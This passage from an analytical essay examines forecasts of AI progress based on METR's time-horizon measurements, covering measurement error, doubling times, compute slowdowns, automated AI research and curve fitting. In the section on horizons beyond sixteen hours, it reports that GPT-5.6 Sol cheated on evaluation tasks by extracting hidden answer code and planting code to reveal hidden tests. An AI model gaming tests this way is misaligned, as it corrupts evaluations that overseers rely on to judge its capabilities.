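ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, quantified several of these problems using code written almost entirely by AI. Including the uncertainty in the human times, which Witkin had expected to be enormous, widened the confidence intervals of the models' horizons by only 14%, because errors on individual tasks largely cancel out. Errors in the same direction would not cancel, so if METR's engineers were faster or slower than typical ones by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months.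 Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, or about half a doubling, which would bring arrival one to four months closer.

### Errors that change the rate

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too high by that factor. The points on the graph all move down together and the doubling time stays the same. Many people defend METR's trend on these grounds, and METR has made a similar argument about errors as large as tenfold. Witkin's answer is that the errors differ between short tasks and long ones. The distinction is easy to write down. Suppose that a task which should count as t minutes gets a measured length of

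m = c × t^g

The factor c moves every horizon by log2(c) doublings. The exponent g changes the rate. Each true doubling is measured as g doublings, so the true doubling time is g times the measured one.

Witkin suspects that g is above 1. He reasons that a one-minute task takes about a minute whoever does it, while a specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. If METR's times for one-minute tasks are right but its eight-hour tasks should count as 96 minutes, g is about 1.35. A measured doubling time of four months would then become 5.4 months, and one of seven months would become 9.5.

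Other errors push g below 1. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence of inflated times, but the inflation is concentrated in short tasks, so it makes progress look slower than it was. Leaving out failed attempts also makes progress look slower. Fewer than half of the attempts at many of the longest tasks succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues expect their ratings of those tasks to be too short.

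An error of this kind has already distorted one trend. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, includes estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who already knew the code a little. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four problems in the "under 15 minutes" category, while two from the one-to-four-hour category took about as long as estimated. Because the easy problems were rated too short, weak models got horizons that were far too low. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose by 5.9 doublings on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.6 on METR's tasks. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

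METR's own figures changed in a similar way in January 2026, when it enlarged its task set and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same difficulty. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie right at the end of the flat stretch, which is another reason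 to treat them with caution.

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias could not be tested for lack of data. If stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, METR's estimates of how long those tasks take would be too low, and progress would be faster than it appears. On the evidence so far, METR's doubling time is uncertain by perhaps 10% or 20% for METR's own kind of task, but the horizon itself could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

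The trend on real work could differ from the trend on benchmarks in slope as well as level. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and practice is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. Growth looks better at 50% success, where the curve rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months.

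### Beyond sixteen hours

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and it is running out of tasks that models usually fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set are meant to take 16 hours or more. On its results page, METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

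METR's estimate of the time horizon was already imprecise for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Cheating also made it hard to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR got a horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts. The lowest figure must come from counting them as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

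The table shows what each figure would mean for the arrival of a one-month horizon.

| Horizon in June 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Arrival at 4 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 3.9 | October 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 71 hours | 1.2 | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| Over 270 hours | none | already passed | already passed |

The first and last figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart. That gap is the largest discrepancy in the starting point, and it comes from a decision about scoring.

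METR has since begun to rely on other kinds of test. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, such as a competition to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget. It has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports first estimates between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The length of the longest task does not cap this measure, but there are no earlier estimates from which to calculate a doubling time.

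METR published its next update of the time horizon in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but their lengths are estimates, so the doubts about METR's human times apply even more strongly to them.

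A forecaster can avoid the least reliable measurements by starting from an older model. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5.3 hours on the enlarged task set. Seven months later, when GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, the trend would have reached 18 hours at the faster pace or 11 at the slower one. These estimates are less than one doubling apart, and the lower one is close to the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the estimate of current capability then also depends on the assumed rate, so a wrong doubling time affects both that estimate and the projection from it.

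## Whether the rate stays constant

"The same rate" can mean the same progress per year or the same progress per unit of input. In the first case, the time horizon grows by the same factor every year. In the second, it grows by the same factor each time developers double the computing power they use:

time remaining = horizon doublings needed × compute doublings per horizon doubling × time per compute doubling

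Both assumptions give the same date as long as computing power keeps growing at its past pace. If that growth slows, progress per year also slows, even if each doubling of computing power still produces as much progress as before.

In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (September 2025), David Rein of METR says he was at first extremely sceptical of plotting progress against time. He expected the inputs to depend on more or less random decisions by AI companies, which would not produce a steady trend. When one appeared anyway, he came to see it as something like an economic model of firms that compete by spending more and more. He says this spending may cause the trend and could run into limits in the wider economy.

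### Which years to measure

The rate also depends on how far back the forecaster looks. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, on both its original tasks and its enlarged set. The table's last column uses the enlarged set and starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. A one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, is five doublings above that.

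| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | summer 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The choice of period moves the date by almost a year and a half, although the starting point and target are the same in every row.

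Because the periods overlap, the figure since 2019 averages a slower early pace with a faster recent one. Comparing single models roughly separates the two. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and METR now estimates 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, so the horizon doubled every 7.3 months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 5.0 months. On METR's original tasks, however, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, so the doubling times become 6.7 months up to GPT-4 and 5.6 months after it. About half of the apparent speed-up after GPT-4 therefore comes from METR's change of tasks.

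A forecaster who looks many years ahead has some reason to use the longest record, which runs from GPT-2 to the reasoning models. It covers several changes in how developers build AI, and more such changes will probably come within five or ten years. The record's oldest points are its least reliable. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged set, so its long trend joins old measurements to new ones. GPT-2 could not work with the software that lets later models act step by step, and Kwa and colleagues assumed that it would fail every longer task.

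Starting in 2023 avoids this problem because METR measured all those models on the same tasks. The date reflects the available data, not any known change in AI that year.

Starting in 2024 makes sense if developers changed how they train their models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have done so by training models to carry out long sequences of actions, using reinforcement learning that rewards a model for completing the task. They think this training is more likely than not to raise the long-run rate, but they also consider that it may have given a one-time boost from easy gains.

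A new kind of training can produce a temporary burst because it starts with a small share of the computing budget. Suppose it begins at 3% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows 3.4-fold. After about two and a half years it will take up half the budget, after which it can't grow much faster than the total. Growth in the horizon would then return to its earlier pace, but the gains would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave AI permanently two years ahead of the old trend. A forecaster who believes this should combine the recent starting point with the old rate, as the top row of the table does.

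Rein recalls that the first version of METR's graph, in December 2024, used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of four months. The researchers then added older models to see whether the trend extended backwards, and this longer series produced the seven-month figure. By the autumn of 2025, according to Rein, the four-month doubling time had predicted new models much better than the seven-month one.

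Measurements from 2025 fit a four-month doubling time better than a seven-month one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February. Nine months later, a seven-month doubling time would have given 146 minutes, and a four-month one 285 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the seven-month projection falls below the interval.

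Rein's best guess was that the four-month trend would continue, but he had very low confidence in it and called fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 data points "pretty sketchy". Poleg's later fit to METR's results file, which included 26 models up to April 2026, gives a similar doubling time of 129 days since 2023, compared with 188 days for the whole series. For a forecast of a year or two, the recent rate seems the better choice. For a longer forecast, the forecaster needs a view about what has been driving the growth and how long that can last.

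### The compute behind the 372 years

The estimate of 372 years from Hanson's survey shows what can go wrong when a forecaster ignores inputs such as computing power. His critics calculated that if computing power kept growing at past rates for another 372 years, the largest training run would use 10^76 operations, 10^53 times as many as GPT-3 needed.

Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation, about 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. The critics accept the extrapolation for the sake of argument and derive an absurd conclusion from it.

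The table applies the same growth rates to two shorter estimates from the 2016 survey. The critics calculated the middle row themselves.

| Estimate | Years from 2020 | Growth in computing power | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | 10^53 | 10^76 operations |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 142 | 10^20 | 10^43 operations |
| 2016 survey, all respondents | 36 | 10^5 | 10^28 operations |

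The reductio is very strong against the first estimate, weaker against the second and ineffective against the third. The critics object to estimates of a few decades for a different reason. The computing power used for the largest models had grown tenfold a year for several years, much faster than the rates in the table, because companies were spending more. Thirty years of growth at that pace would multiply computing power by 10^30, which nobody could pay for.

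One of the argument's three premises is that computing power will keep growing for 372 years. The critics don't believe this, and they acknowledge that their calculation goes past physical limits, but they use the premise because the extrapolation depends on it. If doublings of computing power instead become less frequent, and each still brings the same progress, human-level AI will take longer than 372 years to arrive.

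The critics' argument for an earlier date depends on their next premise, that human-level AI requires far less than 10^76 operations. The comparison with evolution supports this premise well. The premise implies that the experts' 5% cannot have been 5% of the path measured in doublings of computing power.

The remaining premise, that a lack of computing power is holding AI back, is the weakest. If researchers instead need centuries of ideas, most of the 10^76 operations would go unused. Hanson cannot easily give this reply, because he thinks better algorithms depend on better hardware. Others can, but they then need a reason to expect ideas to arrive at a constant rate per year, regardless of changes in the computers researchers use to test them.

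### If computing power grows more slowly

The time horizon has also grown alongside computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the time horizon would change if computing power grew more slowly.

In their model, the horizon depends on "effective" computing power, which is the amount used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need computing power too. As ideas get harder to find, keeping up the same rate of improvement takes ever more experiments. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of computing power for experiments. Both parts of effective computing power then depend on the same input, and since the horizon and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025,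 Whitfill and colleagues derive

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and its doubling time is twice as long. For OpenAI, the company with the most data, the two growth rates were nearly equal, so c is close to 1.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers divided computing power between model size and data. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers inferred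 Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which computing power grows at about its past pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

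A complete freeze in spending would have a larger effect, because computing power would then grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. If the price falls tenfold every 7.7 years, the rate Hanson's critics used, computing power doubles every 2.3 years, and the horizon doubles at the same rate if c equals 1. Five doublings of the horizon would then take almost twelve years, compared with three years at the old pace.

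These delays may be too long. METR's trend since 2024 is more than twice as steep as its trend since 2019, while OpenAI's computing power stayed close to its earlier trend through 2025. Something other than computing power must have contributed, perhaps the new kinds of training, and it might do so again. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow the horizon's growth only somewhat, because companies would put more effort into better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues leave most of this out by assuming that computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits experiments. They point out that this assumption also rules out a case in which AI systems do the research and progress accelerates without new chips.

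### AI systems that do AI research

Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours, and METR's estimates for 2026 models are around that level. If AI adds to the research workforce that improves it, each improvement could speed up the next.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when this loop could sustain acceleration with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Many economic models of research add all researchers into one total. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing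 power on the tasks it can do.

Both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes very efficient but can't do some of the tasks, people doing those tasks hold up the rest. If AI can do nearly everything but remains inefficient, the fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks and each one gets less. Tadepalli measures the return to each kind of improvement as follows:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

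A 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The parameter λ is 1 if researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work, and lower if they do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. Growth keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

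Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The speed of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

A return of 1.07 also implies a nearly constant rate. In the model's long run, each doubling of all the research done so far would raise the growth rate by about 5%, whereas with a return of 0.45 each doubling would lower it by about a third. So even if the loop sustains itself, the acceleration could be too gradual to notice for some time.

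Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and leaves out what those researchers would need for experiments and for training new models. Whitfill and colleagues simplify in nearly the opposite way, with a main model in which progress depends only on experiments. If researchers and experiments both matter, a large supply of AI researchers would soon run short of computing power, and progress would accelerate less than in Tadepalli's successful simulations.

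Each round of improvement also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes superexponential growth from growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Growth can only become infinite at a definite date if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Once the model includes this delay, superexponential growth that never becomes infinite looks much more likely.

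The evidence from 2026 does not show a large acceleration so far. Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up, but that does not rule out a smaller one, and even a 1.5-fold speed-up of everything would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.7 months. Poleg's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 129 days, is almost the same as METR's January estimate of 131 days, so the models released between the two estimates did not noticeably steepen the trend. This is weak evidence, because METR can hardly measure the strongest of those models. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal results with METR's trend also suggests slower growth on real research tasks, at least at an 80% success rate.

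Reports of much faster coding are compatible with a nearly constant rate of progress. Suppose coding takes up a quarter of the time in AI research and AI makes it three times as fast. Research overall then goes 1.2 times as fast, because the other three quarters of the work still take as long as before. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, overall progress is only 1.1 times as fast. A four-month doubling time would fall to about 3.6 months.

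People can misjudge the speed-up too. Rein describes a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 20% on average, and the developers were poor at estimating the effect. AI has helped write code for years, so the measured trend already includes some of its contribution. Automation will speed up the trend only if that contribution starts to grow faster than it has so far.

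### Do long tasks need new skills?

Another argument for acceleration does not depend on AI contributing to research. When an AI system completes one-hour tasks but fails at ten-hour tasks, it must lack some skill that the longer tasks need. Going from six minutes to an hour may take many new skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, but someone who can work well for a year probably has most of the skills needed to work well for ten. If AI systems learn skills at a constant rate and each doubling of the horizon requires fewer new ones, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

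This argument also extrapolates at a constant rate, but it counts skills instead of doublings. Nobody has a list of the skills or has measured how fast AI learns them. The last few might be the hardest to learn, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to train on than of short tasks, and each project involves much more information. AI systems may also acquire skills gradually, for example by getting steadily better at planning without ever fully mastering it.

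Fithian found that difficulty for AI climbs steadily as tasks lengthen beyond 30 minutes, which suggests that the number of missing skills does not taper off within the range METR can measure. It could still taper off for tasks that take weeks or months, where there is little data.

Kwa and colleagues also argue from the definition of the scale that if anyone ever builds an AI with an infinite horizon, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. But this doesn't establish when the acceleration would start, so it is no reason to predict an earlier date for a forecaster who already thought a finite horizon, such as one month or ten years, would be enough.

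An infinite horizon may not be a dramatic event. One could measure chess computers by how long a grandmaster would have to think per move to beat the best one. This number would have risen for years and become infinite soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, while computer chess kept improving at an ordinary pace throughout. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about METR's measure, which can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same.

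Kwa and colleagues tried one superexponential curve, a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date, but it fitted the data poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters because they had only twelve leading models, and a two-parameter exponential already fitted these so well that they expected a more flexible curve to fit noise. A forecaster can still assume, say, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, but the 10% will be the forecaster's judgement rather than an estimate from the data.

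### Curves that level off

The same data can support a forecast of slowing growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, rises fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

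They also built a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a bonus from reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When both parts follow sigmoids, basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The horizon's growth looks exponential for a while because the reasoning bonus grows quickly as basic ability levels off.

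Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error against the measured horizons, so lower numbers mean a closer fit.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not fair. They chose that sigmoid to minimise the error reported in the table, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. When horizons are measured in minutes, an error of five minutes counts the same whether the true value is two seconds or three hours. On METR's logarithmic scale, mistaking two seconds for five minutes is an error of about seven doublings. A curve therefore does well in the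 table mainly by getting the newest models right.

Its last row shows how much the fitting method matters. A product of two exponentials can match METR's single exponential if the reasoning bonus is set to almost zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. The product's error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it differently, using the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their combined models have more parameters than METR's line.

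The choice of the 15 models also matters. The list ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 173 minutes on METR's original tasks. It omits Claude Opus 4.5, which came out the same month and had a horizon of 289 minutes.

Newer measurements are evidence against the single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so the curve's maximum must be roughly three to five hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, was 14 and a half hours, and even the lower end of its wide interval was six hours.

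The model with two sigmoids stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levelled off. METR's seven-month doubling trend would have raised the time horizon from Codex-Max's 173 minutes to about six hours by then, but METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more that spring. Both curves seem to have been too low, although the newest measurements are very imprecise.

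This does not refute the reasoning behind the model. Ge and colleagues describe exponential growth as a series of separate advances, each starting as the previous one levels off. On that view, extending METR's straight line means predicting that new advances will keep arriving. They say no one can tell from the data whether another advance as large as reasoning will come, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

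The idea is hard to test because any later burst of progress could count as a new advance. It would become a testable forecast if someone named the next advance before it arrived, or set a date after which the horizon should stop rising without one. Kwa and colleagues expected this difficulty, writing that the early part of a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential, and that until growth visibly slows it is "essentially impossible to predict" when it will level off.

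## How errors in each input reach the date

Sensitivity is how far the date moves when one input changes by a given amount. An input's uncertainty contribution is how much of the spread in the date comes from that input, which depends on both its sensitivity and how poorly forecasters know it. If METR knew the doubling time to the day, for example, it would add nothing to the spread, even though changing it would move the date a long way. The common claim that the remaining distance is the most sensitive input could refer to either quantity.

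### Distance and rate

Suppose AI systems have 40 points to go on a test and gain 10 points a year, so they need four years. If the distance is really 10% longer, or the rate 10% lower, they need about 4.4 years. A small percentage error in the distance therefore changes the arrival date about as much as the same percentage error in the rate.

Large errors in the distance and the rate have different effects because the formula divides by the rate. A 50% error in the distance changes a four-year wait to two or six years, while a 50% error in the rate changes it to 2.7 or eight years. Uncertainty about the rate therefore moves the late end of a forecast more than the early end.

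A small percentage error in the target can be a large percentage error in the distance left to cover. If the best score is 60 and the target moves from 100 to 110, the target rises by 10% and the distance by 25%. If the best score is 90, the same change doubles the distance. At a rate of 10 points a year, the change delays the date by one year in both cases.

For a quantity that doubles, let N be the number of doublings to go and τ the doubling time, so that the time remaining is N × τ. If the true values are N + ΔN and τ + Δτ, the forecast is wrong by

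(N + ΔN)(τ + Δτ) − Nτ = τ × ΔN + N × Δτ + ΔN × Δτ

When both errors are small, their product is negligible, which leaves

change in date ≈ τ × error in N + N × error in τ

Each doubling the forecaster overlooks adds one doubling time to the time needed to reach the target, whether the target is near or far. Each extra month per doubling adds N months, one for each doubling needed, so errors in the rate shift the date more for distant targets.

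Dividing the formula by Nτ shows that the percentage error in the time remaining is roughly the sum of the percentage errors in N and τ. Whichever input is proportionally less certain, the distance (N) or the rate (τ), therefore contributes more of the uncertainty.

For example, ten doublings of four months each take 40 months. If the number of doublings could be off by two, or 20%, the date could be off by eight months. If the doubling time could be off by one month, or 25%, the date could be off by ten months. When the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined uncertainty is √(8² + 10²), or about 13 months. Knowing the exact number of doublings would reduce it only to ten months, because the doubling time would still be uncertain.

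An error in the doubling time matters more when the target is more doublings away. Suppose the target could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which is 3.3 doublings, and the doubling time by 25%. The two errors shift the date equally when the target is 3.3 / 0.25, or about 13, doublings away, and the doubling time contributes more beyond that. But forecasters are often less sure where to put a distant milestone, which increases the target's contribution as well.

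Errors in the two inputs can also be linked. In fractional-progress forecasts, one expert judgement sets both the distance and the rate, so a mistake in that judgement affects both. In time-horizon forecasts, linked errors can either cancel out or compound.

An error in METR's task times cancels out if it stretches every doubling by the same factor. If a true doubling shows up as 1.35 doublings on METR's scale, a measured doubling time of four months means a true doubling time of 5.4 months. But a target six measured doublings away is only 4.4 true doublings away, so both calculations give 24 months. The date is wrong only if the forecaster sets the target in true working time and reads it off METR's scale without converting it. A target six true doublings away would take 32 months to reach, but the forecaster would calculate 24.

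A mistake about the newest model has the opposite effect. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which makes it a doubtful starting point. He adds that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. A forecaster who overestimates the last point on the graph starts too close to the target and draws too steep a line.

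The next table shows how much this can matter. Its rate comes from just two models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and Opus 4.6, a year later.

| True horizon of Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time | Doublings to 167 hours | Months to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.2 months | 5.1 | 26 |
| 12 hours | 3.4 months | 3.8 | 13 |
| 66 hours | 2.0 months | 1.3 | 3 |

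With the doubling time fixed at 3.4 months, uncertainty in the starting point alone would give a range of 4 to 17 months instead of 3 to 26. Fitting a line through many models reduces the problem because each point then has less influence on the slope.

### METR's tenfold error

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* says its forecasts change little under large measurement errors. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at a seven-month doubling time. The same error would move the date by 13 months at a four-month doubling time and by less than 10 months at 89 days.

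An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope of the trend on a log scale, and Kwa and colleagues have a good reason to expect many errors to be of this kind. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so if METR happened to choose easy ones, every model's horizon would come out too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

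But METR's claim doesn't account for errors in the rate, and METR is fairly confident only that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon, which was 7.4 doublings short of one month. AI would reach a one-month horizon in under two years at four doublings a year, in early 2027, but would take more than seven years at one doubling a year, until the summer of 2032. METR's range for the rate therefore moves the date by five and a half years, almost three times as much as the tenfold measurement error does.

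### The one-month forecast

Kwa and colleagues' own forecast has a much narrower range. Around their central estimate of mid-2029, the 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The paper's introduction puts the late end at mid-2031, but the interval's stated width of about two years fits mid-2030.)

The central date depends on whether the forecast starts from the fitted line or from the latest model's result. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, a forecaster starting from o3 would expect a one-month horizon at the end of 2028. The central date is about half a year later because it comes from extending the fitted line, and o3 was above that line. Starting from the line makes sense if o3 was temporarily ahead of the trend. If o3's result was an early sign of faster growth, the line reaches o3's horizon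 too late and also rises too slowly.

To measure how much the date depended on noise in the data, Kwa and colleagues changed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculated the date each time. In three tests they resampled the tasks, the attempts or the models, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. In a fourth they varied technical settings, such as how much weight the fit gives to groups of similar tasks. In a fifth they multiplied the length of each task by a random factor about as large as the differences between the times people had taken.

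The interval is narrow because almost none of these changes made the doubling time much longer than eight months. A rough calculation gives nearly the same range. The line reaches one month in mid-2029, after about 7.4 doublings from April 2025. With doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the ends of METR's confidence interval for the rate, those doublings end in August 2028 and February 2030. A 19% uncertainty in the rate can therefore account for most of the spread in METR's forecast.

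The fifth test is weaker than it sounds because its random factors are independent, so tasks that become too long offset tasks that become too short. If METR's contractors were slower than typical engineers on every task, the test would not detect the resulting shift in the date, which ErnestScribbler estimates could be about eight months.

The tests also assume that the trend will continue and that METR's tasks resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues write that these two questions "are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty", but the interval doesn't account for them. So by their account, the chance that the true date lies between mid-2028 and mid-2030 must be well below 80%.

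The paper's alternative forecast confirms this. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 brings the date forward by about 2.5 years, which is more than the whole width of the interval. The paper reports little confidence in this version because it rests on seven models, but changing only the period still moves the date outside the stated range.

### Comparing the target with the rate

The next table varies both the target and the rate, starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. The targets are a month, a year and a century of working time, which cover the range Kokotajlo considered. The rates are the fast trend since 2024, the four-month doubling time several forecasters now use, and the long-run doubling time of seven months. METR measured these doubling times at 50% success, so using them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast.

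| Target | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Months at 89 days per doubling | Months at 4 months per doubling | Months at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (1 month) | 5.8 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | 9.3 | 27 | 37 | 65 |
| 200,000 hours (100 years) | 16.0 | 47 | 64 | 112 |

The dates run from October 2027 to September 2035. Going from the lowest target to the highest delays arrival by 41 months at the middle rate, and going from the fastest rate to the slowest delays it by 38 months with the middle target. Target and rate matter about equally here because the highest target requires 2.8 times as many doublings as the lowest, and the longest doubling time is 2.4 times the shortest.

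The starting horizon matters much less, since a twofold error in it moves every date by only one doubling time. It would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand to move the date as much as changing the target horizon from a month to a century.

Whether the distance is the main problem depends on what else the forecaster is already sure of. If a forecaster is sure that a one-month horizon is enough and doubts only the rate, the date can vary by 23 months. If the forecaster trusts the four-month doubling time but can't choose a target, the date can vary by 41 months, all because of the distance.

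Mistakes in the same direction add up to more than their separate effects. Relative to the middle cell, the century target alone adds 27 months and the slow rate alone adds 28, but the bottom right cell, which combines them, is 75 months later. The other 20 months are the product ΔN × Δτ, which the approximate formula drops. They arise because the extra 6.6 doublings take seven months each instead of four.

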